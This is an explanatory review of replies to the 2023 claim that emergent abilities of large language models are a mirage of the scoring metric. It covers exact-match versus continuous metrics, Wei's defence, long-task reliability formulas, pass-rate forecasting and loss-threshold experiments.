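# Replies to the claim that emergent abilities of language models are a mirage

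## What the mirage paper claimed and what a reply must show

An emergent ability of a large language model is one that small models lack and larger models have, with little sign of it in between. Researchers collected well over a hundred examples in the early 2020s. Then three Stanford computer scientists, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the examples came from the way researchers scored the models and not from any sudden change in the models. Replies were still appearing in 2026. They dispute different parts of the argument, and some dispute claims the paper never made.

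### Loss, scale and the 2022 definition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the next token better across a huge body of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error, where the error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

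Loss falls very regularly as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in model size, in data and in computing power, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The textbook form of such a scaling law, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

loss(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

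where C is size, data or compute, L∞ is a floor that more scale does not remove, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks.

Scores on particular tasks did not always improve so predictably. The standard example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the family, tested each kind of sum on 2,000 random problems and gave credit only for an exactly correct answer. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that on three-digit addition, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Both sides argued over this example, though leading models no longer have trouble with such sums.

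Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) based a definition on such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, the curve stays near chance up to some threshold, then climbs well above chance. The threshold can differ between model families. For one set of arithmetic tasks, Wei and colleagues put it at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google family.

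Schaeffer and colleagues drew two properties from this definition. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present over a small range of scale. Unpredictability means that nobody could have said beforehand at what scale the ability would appear.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Their explanation needs only a little algebra. Take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, N, and suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law:

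loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

This version has no floor, which does little harm for arithmetic, where a sum has one right answer. Because loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token, that probability is

p = exp(−loss(N))

and it rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Next, the researcher chooses a metric. Exact match gives one point if the whole output equals the target and nothing otherwise. If the answer has L tokens, and errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is about p^L. Token edit distance counts the tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, and its expected value is about L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens the two metrics give this:

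| Chance p of a correct token | Loss per token | Exact match, p^5 | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

From the top row to the bottom, p less than doubles, but exact match rises about 25-fold. Edit distance, measured on the same answers from the same models, changes linearly with p.

A small test makes the jump look sharper. At p = 0.2 the expected exact-match score is 0.00032, so a model tried on 2,000 problems would on average get fewer than one right and would appear to have no ability. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect, since the whole climb can fall between two neighbouring points on the graph. Schaeffer and colleagues use p^L as an approximation and concede that errors on different tokens are not really independent.

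Multiple-choice questions need separate treatment because the answer may be a single token. Accuracy on such a question is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. The Brier score instead changes continuously with the model's probabilities. It is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the ideal (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so a perfect model scores 0. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its accuracy goes from 0 to 1, while its Brier score only improves from 0.605 to 0.405. (The mirage paper's formula for two options includes only one of the two equal terms, which halves these numbers.) Benchmark accuracy is an average over many questions, so it jumps only if many answers change from wrong to right at about the same model scale.

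All of this assumes that p rises smoothly on the task in question, which scaling laws do not guarantee. They describe an average over a broad range of text. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, as Ganguli and colleagues point out, and performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages do.

The premise had support, at least for arithmetic, before the dispute began. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that loss on the correct answer to arithmetic problems improved smoothly with model size, though it also describes "phases of learning". When the researchers asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, mid-sized models gave most of the probability to George Washington both times, and only larger models distinguished between the two questions. Wei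 and colleagues also measured loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved at model sizes where the ordinary scores were still near the bottom. They warned that exact-match scoring can make gradual gains look like emergence, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation because many of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

### The three tests

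The mirage paper added to these earlier hints a set of predictions that could fail. Schaeffer and colleagues first returned to arithmetic, collecting answers on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition from the four GPT-3 models then open to the public (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The longer answers showed the familiar jump when scored by exact match, but steady improvement when scored by token edit distance. They then generated more test problems and found that every model scored above chance even on exact match, with accuracy falling roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

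Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not persuaded by the mirage claim in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Answering 2724 when the sum is 9724 is wrong by only one token in edit distance but by 7,000 in value, so they argue that the metric rewards resemblance more than arithmetic. They also object that the graph with the extra test data uses a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The first objection is a fair criticism of what edit distance measures. The second is only partly relevant, because the mirage claim allows exact match to rise steeply and holds only that a smooth p is enough to produce the rise. The small number of models is a more serious problem. There were only four, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a smooth line through four points cannot rule out a break within that 26-fold gap.

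The second test checked whether emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, depended on the metric. If emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Of the cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. They also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, and the jumps disappeared.

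The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. The count of 5 in 39 depends on a cut-off for an "emergence score", which divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical step from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues report that the cut-off was 100, and they note that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. The LaMDA result is better evidence because it changes only the metric and keeps the tasks and models fixed, but it covers only a handful of tasks.

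For the third test, the team turned to image models, where nobody had reported emergence, and tried to create it. They trained small networks of increasing size to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy rose in the ordinary way. When they gave credit only if a network got every digit in a group right, a sudden ability appeared. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters, and with networks that compress and rebuild photographs, where they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off. Miranda, in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), compares this to an interventional experiment, in which researchers change one variable and watch the effect. The image experiments show that a harsh metric can produce a jump, but they cannot settle whether one did so in any particular language-model case.

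### What the authors did not claim

The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. In their section on limitations, Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their message is that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". Elsewhere they allow that some abilities may appear abruptly while others seem to do so because of the metric. They could not query several of the models in the original reports, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also grant that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and say they know of no study on whether human judgement has a threshold.

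The claim became broader in public. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes Schaeffer on artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The mirage paper's experiments do not show this, because they find a smooth curve in hindsight by rescoring a family of models that had already been trained. Prediction would require extrapolating from small models to a large one that nobody has trained yet, which the paper does not attempt.

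Whether a reply succeeds depends on which claim it targets. One well-measured ability that jumps under every sensible metric would refute the broad claim, that emergence is always an artifact of measurement, but not the narrow one.

### Sharp, unpredictable, and where the change happens

A score can be all-or-nothing and still be predictable, so a reply must specify whether it is defending sharpness or unpredictability. Someone who has fitted p on small models can use p^L to predict a larger model's exact-match score. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-4 on part of HumanEval, a test in which a program either passes or fails. According to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), the negative logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in computing power, and OpenAI extrapolated it successfully over about three orders of magnitude.

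A smooth metric does not make a score predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by the mirage team and several others, tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question tracked computing power. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions showed a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when that probability was rescaled to count only the listed options, because the score then also depended on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate with scale. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the predictability. These results undercut the 2023 mirage paper's habit of writing "smooth, continuous, predictable" as if the three properties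 went together.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had already argued in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities are in that sense still unpredictable. The formula p^L partly answers her objection, but only for tasks on which someone has measured p and found that it changes predictably with scale.

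A reply also has to specify what its horizontal axis measures. The mirage claim concerns families of models that differ in size. Grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples, happens over time within one training run, as does the formation of induction heads, parts of a network that continue repeated patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish grokking from emergence in an appendix for this reason. An abrupt change within a run does not contradict their claim about model families, but it does weaken the presumption that networks only improve gradually. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes forecasts of such changes, tested on 466 training runs of a grokking system, although calibration fitted under one set of conditions did not carry over to others. Du and colleagues (2024) combine model size and training time in one analysis by plotting task scores against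 pretraining loss for checkpoints from models of several sizes.

Replies also differ on whether the jump is in the score or in the model's internal mechanism. Jason Wei's 2023 reply defends all-or-nothing scoring for tasks where only the right answer is useful. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), think that benchmark curves of any shape are the wrong evidence, and that a claim of emergence needs a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. On that view, a model could reorganise internally while its benchmark curve stays steady, and p^L alone could produce a steep curve. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers evidence about both scores and mechanisms. The probability of the correct token itself rose sharply, both during training and across model sizes, which contradicts the premise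 that p changes smoothly. Patching a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, could also bring out an ability before the model would have shown it unaided.

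## Jason Wei's reply and the argument from all-or-nothing tasks

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, answered the mirage claim in a May 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He agreed that some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another metric, but argued that for many tasks exact match is what people want. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he saw no use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Researchers also work to raise whatever score a benchmark reports, so he thought the score should measure the behaviour people care about.

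By contrast, Stanford HAI argues that exact match hides the gradual gains of small models, because it scores an answer that is off by one digit no better than one that is off by a billion. Exact match measures whether a model is usable as a calculator, while partial credit gives some idea of how close it is to becoming one. Schaeffer and colleagues were asking whether the model itself changed suddenly, and the usefulness of a score does not settle that question.

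Accuracy also has the advantage of having been chosen first. BIG-Bench's contributors picked their metrics without knowing what the scaling curves would look like, whereas the mirage paper adopted token edit distance after the jump in arithmetic had been reported. An analyst who has already seen a curve can nearly always find a transformation that straightens it. The mirage side can reasonably reply that partial credit for a nearly correct answer is an ordinary idea, and that the Brier score is decades older than large language models. But to remove the suspicion of hindsight, someone would have to fix the metric in advance and then use it to predict how a larger model will do.

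Wei similarly wrote that a smooth surrogate metric would be very significant if it let people predict the all-or-nothing score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. The early improvement in loss that his 2022 paper reported had not been enough to forecast when accuracy would rise. He suggested testing a surrogate by measuring loss and accuracy on a set of small models, extrapolating the loss to a large one, and converting the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy. Tianshi Li raised nearly the same objection in Quanta Magazine, saying that the jumps are still unpredictable.

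### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei also denied that a change of metric always removes the jump. In one BIG-Bench task, models convert between English spelling and the International Phonetic Alphabet. Cross-entropy loss on the correct answer is a continuous metric, but on this task it has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. He found that scores on several BIG-Bench metrics that give some partial credit also rose sharply at the same threshold.

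The phonetic example is the more damaging of the two. A metric that gives partial credit can still be steep. BLEU, a standard score for translations, counts matching runs of up to four words, and the chance of getting four words in a row right is a product of four probabilities. Loss does not have this problem. But the example covers only one task and a few model sizes, and an apparent kink between neighbouring sizes could be a steep but smooth stretch. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, made the argument more generally, telling Quanta Magazine that the literature still shows discontinuities as models grow, even with one-step predictions or continuous metrics.

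Emergence plots usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and some critics suspected that a linear one would smooth out the jump. Wei redrew one of his plots with a linear axis, and the spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters was still there. He must be right that the logarithmic axis doesn't create the jump, because stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis cannot turn a flat section of a curve into a rising one.

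The other complaint is that the models tested are too few and too far apart in size. Nobody expects adding one parameter to a million-parameter model to raise its score from chance to 90%, so with enough sizes in between, the curve would presumably be smooth. Wei called this reasonable in theory, but argued that scores still stay flat up to some size and then start to climb, and that nobody can predict the climb by extending the flat part. He noted that OpenAI could forecast some of GPT-4's results from far smaller models, but that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. He is now defending unpredictability rather than sharpness in the strict sense, and his defence assumes that the flat part really is flat and not just too low for an ordinary test to register.

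Wei ended with two kinds of case that he found especially convincing. One is tasks on which accuracy falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. The p^L account cannot produce that curve, because if p, the chance of a correct token, rises steadily, p^L rises too. The premise of steady improvement must therefore fail on these tasks, either for the correct answer or for the wrong answers that compete with it. But a U-shaped curve can still be smooth, so these tasks are better evidence that performance is hard to predict than that it changes abruptly.

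His other case was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is prompted to write out its reasoning before answering. This lowers the scores of small models and greatly raises those of large ones. Wei thinks small models cannot sustain a long chain of reasoning, and that their attempts at one lead them to worse answers. The example is weak evidence of a jump. Suppose that across a model family, accuracy rises smoothly from 10% to 20% without written reasoning and from 5% to 50% with it. At some size the technique stops hurting and starts helping, although neither curve jumps. The example works better as a warning about forecasting, since a team that tried the technique only on small models would have dropped it.

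Wei held the same position in September 2024. In slides from that month, *Intuitions on language models*, he sorted 202 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their accuracy curves and labelled 33% emergent, 29% smoothly increasing and 22% flat. In one slide, three models of increasing size are given an English sentence to translate into Spanish. The two smaller models repeat the English, and the largest translates it. In another post, *Some intuitions about large language models*, Wei repeats that simple extrapolation from smaller models does not predict emergence. Because the curves plot accuracy, the 33% is evidence of how common the pattern is, but not of what causes it.

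### Tasks with many steps

The all-or-nothing argument is stronger for long tasks than for two-digit sums. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave it a general form in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows continuously with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time, then climbs quickly. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, are similar because many steps have to succeed together and one mistake can throw off everything after it. Barak accepts the mirage paper's mathematics but doesn't think it makes the jumps unreal, because success at the whole task is often what matters.

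The p^L formula carries over from tokens to steps: if a model cannot recover from a mistake, it completes H steps with probability p^H, where p is now its chance of getting each step right. Setting this equal to one half and solving for H gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step, p | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
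|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 99% |

When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes the horizon ten times longer, though it would hardly change the score on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

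A sharp jump in performance can still be predictable. A coach who records the athlete's best jump every week can estimate when she will clear a metre, and a developer who knows how p changes with scale can likewise estimate when a model will start to succeed at the task. The hurdle argument therefore supports the claim that abilities emerge sharply, but not the claim that they emerge unpredictably. Sanmi Koyejo, the mirage paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the transition "is much more predictable than people give it credit for."

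Barak partly answers this by noting that people often do not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone or anything has solved it. They then have no measure of gradual progress. Someone might predict a model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot. Estimates must also be precise, because a developer who puts p at 0.998 when it is really 0.999 will predict half the true horizon. The mirage side's reply therefore works where someone can name the steps and measure rare errors accurately, as in arithmetic, but much of the work that people want from AI agents does not meet those conditions.

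### What happens on long tasks

The horizon formula assumes that p stays constant and that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tried were nearly perfect on the first step. But the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

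Accuracy fell partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, the models did worse at turn 100 as that share rose. Larger models coped better with long records, but they did not cope better with errors in the record. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer had steady accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

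Reasoning models also managed far more steps within a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. These results date from 2025, but they illustrate the formula. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Both would then score above 99.9% on a test of single steps.

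Results on more realistic work depart from the formula in a different direction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, which gives the same exponential curve as p^H. He withdrew the suggestion in February 2026, as Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. If H is now the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the curve is

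chance of success at length t = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

When k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. An agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would be 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes if k = 1, but only on tasks of about half a minute if k = 0.6. On a 100-hour task, however, its chance of success would be 0.1% if k = 1 and 6% if k = 0.6. Ord cautions that a different curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer, so nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

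A falling failure rate could mean that agents notice and repair their mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues' task score does not allow for. It could also mean that errors cluster in tasks that don't suit the model. Suppose a model gets every step right on half its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks rather than the 37% in the table. Such clustering makes whole-task success rise less steeply than p^L implies, while errors that cause further errors make long tasks harder than it implies. An average error rate from short tasks is therefore a poor basis for predicting success on long ones.

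### Forecasting an all-or-nothing score

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast such scores directly in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Like Wei, they thought that smooth metrics reveal too little about the scores people care about, so they kept the pass-or-fail score and measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same problem until it succeeds once or twice or reaches about 100,000 attempts. Dividing successes by attempts estimates the chance of passing, even when that chance is one in ten thousand. Scores that would have appeared as zeros turned out to be small positive numbers that rose with model size.

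The team trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and derived a law for the pass rate from the scaling law for loss:

pass rate = exp(−c · N^(−α))

This is p^L again, with the length of the answer absorbed into c. If the law holds, a graph of log(−log(pass rate)) against log N is a straight line. The researchers fitted the law to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's results on each problem. Where small models passed too rarely to give a usable curve, the researchers predicted the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a pass rate, which is almost exactly the test Wei had described.

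| Task | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's abstract gives the first of these results, a deviation of 0.05%. The prediction for Emoji Movie, a task that researchers often cite as emergent, was 19% too high. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one down, and its pass rates all stayed below 6%. So the forecasts show that the part of the curve Wei's defence assumed was flat was in fact not flat, but they stop before the steep part. The method does not yet work for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing hides the small differences it relies on.

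Hu and colleagues also found abilities that do not follow their law. They tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, performance improved smoothly but faster than the law allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed every attempt, which left too few data points to judge.

The researchers proved that the number of steps a task needs cannot explain the acceleration. If every step follows the law, the curve for the whole task bends the other way, because the easy steps improve early and the hardest ones then slow progress. They suggest that a model contains several internal mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. They admit they tested this idea only superficially, and each task had just 20 questions. If the acceleration is real, it is a better argument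 for unpredictability than the hurdle, since it does not depend on a harsh metric or a long chain of steps.

Researchers have since forecast much higher scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted benchmark scores directly to training compute, without a surrogate, with −log(score) falling as a power law. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. Across twelve benchmarks, including exact-match and pass-or-fail ones, the average error was two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K set of maths problems. They found that going through a surrogate gave poorer predictions, because the errors of the two stages compound. However, they fitted the law only to runs that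 scored at least five points above chance, since lower scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore predict how scores will keep rising once they have started to, but it doesn't answer Wei's question of when the rise will start.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of progress in models that cannot yet solve a problem. They feed a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example how often the expert's token is among its top five guesses. Using the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model, they forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss, although loss did much better on one of the easier benchmarks. This test used a single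 training run, not models of different sizes. Patel and colleagues have not yet used the method to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems, where small models' scores are least useful for predicting how larger models will do.

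## Pretraining experiments on loss thresholds and continuous metrics

The plots that Wei defended have model size or compute on the horizontal axis, and both are rough guides to how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B can beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters to its 13 billion, on a set of multiple-choice exam questions called MMLU, because Meta trained it on more, better-filtered text. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore compared models by pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They also trained their own models, so they could test each one many times during training and score it in several ways.

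### Equal loss, equal scores

The team, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained three main models. It trained the models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, and the one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. All three had the same tokenizer, basic architecture and corpus, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point, and tested it on twelve datasets. The datasets, six in English and six in Chinese, ranged from trivia and reading comprehension to exams and maths problems.

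A checkpoint from the middle of a long run may not be comparable to a finished model, because developers usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of training. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models to completion. These had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens.

In both sets of runs, models with the same loss got about the same score, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. When the researchers plotted the three main models' scores against compute instead, the points for different sizes no longer fell on one curve for most tasks. Published results for two open model families, LLaMA and Pythia, also fitted the pattern, except that the largest LLaMA model did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss.

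Scores on eight of the twelve datasets improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set called C-Eval, the maths set GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at guessing level until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then rose. Until then, MMLU accuracy stayed around 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The three main models also showed turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's 2022 paper listed as emergent.

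The results from the 28 smaller models support the finding that models with equal loss get equal scores. But these models stayed close to guessing level on the four harder datasets, so all the evidence for a turning point comes from three training runs. The contrast between the eight easier datasets and the four harder ones may also be less fundamental than it looks. An untrained model can only guess on any of them, so the easier tasks may have had thresholds too, which the models passed before the first checkpoint.

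### A guessing baseline for the Brier score

Accuracy is an all-or-nothing metric, so a flat stretch in accuracy could hide gradual progress. To check, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, on which lower is better. The trend in both metrics changed at about the same loss as the trend in accuracy. But the Brier score had also been improving before that point, which looks like the hidden progress the mirage claim predicts.

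They reply that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. In both benchmarks, each of the four letters is the right answer equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on A scores 0 when the answer is A and 2 when it is anything else, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. More generally, a model that ignores the question and always gives the four options the probabilities q₁ to q₄ has an average score of

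Brier = 0.5 + q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄²

When a model is guessing among four options, its average Brier score is lowest if it gives each option equal probability. A model that just stops favouring one letter will therefore move from 1.5 towards 0.75. Du and colleagues treat 0.75 as the guessing baseline, and their models did not beat it until the loss had reached the threshold.

| Model's behaviour on four options | Brier score | Average probability of correct answer | Accuracy |
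|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 1.5 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Always 0.7 on A and 0.1 on each other letter | 1.02 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Always 0.25 on each letter | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Always certain, and right 40% of the time | 1.2 | 0.40 | 40% |

But they go too far in saying that no improvement is real while the Brier score is above 0.75. The model in the last row has learned something, but its overconfidence gives it a worse Brier score than uniform guessing. The average probability of the correct answer is a better test, because it is 0.25 for every model that ignores the question. On MMLU and C-Eval, this average did not improve before the threshold either, so the conclusion holds for those two benchmarks.

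Du and colleagues also apply the argument to the mirage paper's LaMDA result, in which jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided each score by the number of options. If so, the guessing baseline is 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five, and only the largest LaMDA model beat it. The smooth improvement among the smaller models might then mean only that they became less overconfident. This weakens some of the mirage paper's better evidence, but it does not show that the improvement was abrupt, since a curve can pass smoothly through the guessing level. Berti and colleagues add that one of the four tasks had not looked emergent under the original metric.

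### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If guessing counts as 0, the score of a model with loss L is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the loss threshold and f rises as the loss falls. To connect this with model size, they use the scaling law for a fixed amount of training text:

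L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N₀ and α are positive constants, and L∞ is again the loss floor. A model has the ability once L(N) is no higher than η, which means that

(N₀/N)^α ≤ η − L∞

Taking both sides to the power 1/α and solving for N gives the size threshold:

N ≥ N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

As an illustration with invented values, let η = 2.2, L∞ = 1.7, α = 0.25 and N₀ = 500 million. Then η − L∞ is 0.5, and 0.5^(−4) is 16, so the ability appears at 16 times N₀, or 8 billion parameters. Loss falls smoothly from about 2.30 at 4 billion parameters to 2.12 at 16 billion, while the score stays at zero up to 8 billion and then starts to rise. The required size is very sensitive to η. If the true threshold were 2.15, the model would need about 12 billion parameters, so a threshold of "about 2.2" gives only a loose estimate of size. If η is below L∞, no model trained on that amount of text will be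 large enough.

### How much the threshold shows

The formula allows the score to jump at η, but in the experiments it rose gradually from guessing level. The curve's slope changes, but there is no visible jump. This is a weaker effect than what Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo called sharpness. The result still contradicts the premise behind their explanation, because on two benchmarks the probability of the right answer did not improve steadily as the loss fell.

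The result is better evidence of unpredictability. Flat scores do not show where the threshold lies, and the researchers learned that it was near 2.2 only because their models crossed it. Another developer cannot reuse the number, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared set of test documents, with a correction for vocabulary size. Even then, equal loss may not guarantee equal ability. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their emergent abilities after a shift in the data.

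The two maths datasets are weaker evidence against the mirage claim because the researchers scored them only by exact match. A GSM8K answer follows several steps of written reasoning, and on this kind of task p^L stays near zero for a long time. The English test has only 1,319 questions, too few to detect a very low success rate.

There is separate evidence of thresholds in loss itself. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into a large body of web text and measured how much of the biographical information models learned. Learning changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the mix. Both changes also appeared in the loss on held-out text. The biographies were artificial, but the result is closer to a real jump than the kink on MMLU.

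### Knowledge or answer format

MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice exams, so models might stay at guessing level because they have not learned how to answer in that format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute emergent trends on MMLU to this, citing earlier work by Hu and Frank. In their own experiment, they took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix, with different random values each time. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the models scored close to 0%, well below guessing, because they failed to handle the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around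 guessing level or better.

Du and colleagues' models were already at 25% before the threshold, so they were not failing in this way. But they could still have had trouble matching answers to letters. For example, a model may give "Paris" a high probability as the capital of France, yet fail to choose C when Paris is option C. Cloze scoring can separate the two skills because it leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the full wording of each option. If checkpoints with a loss above 2.2 beat guessing on cloze scoring but not on letters, the answer format would explain the threshold. Du and colleagues do not report that comparison.

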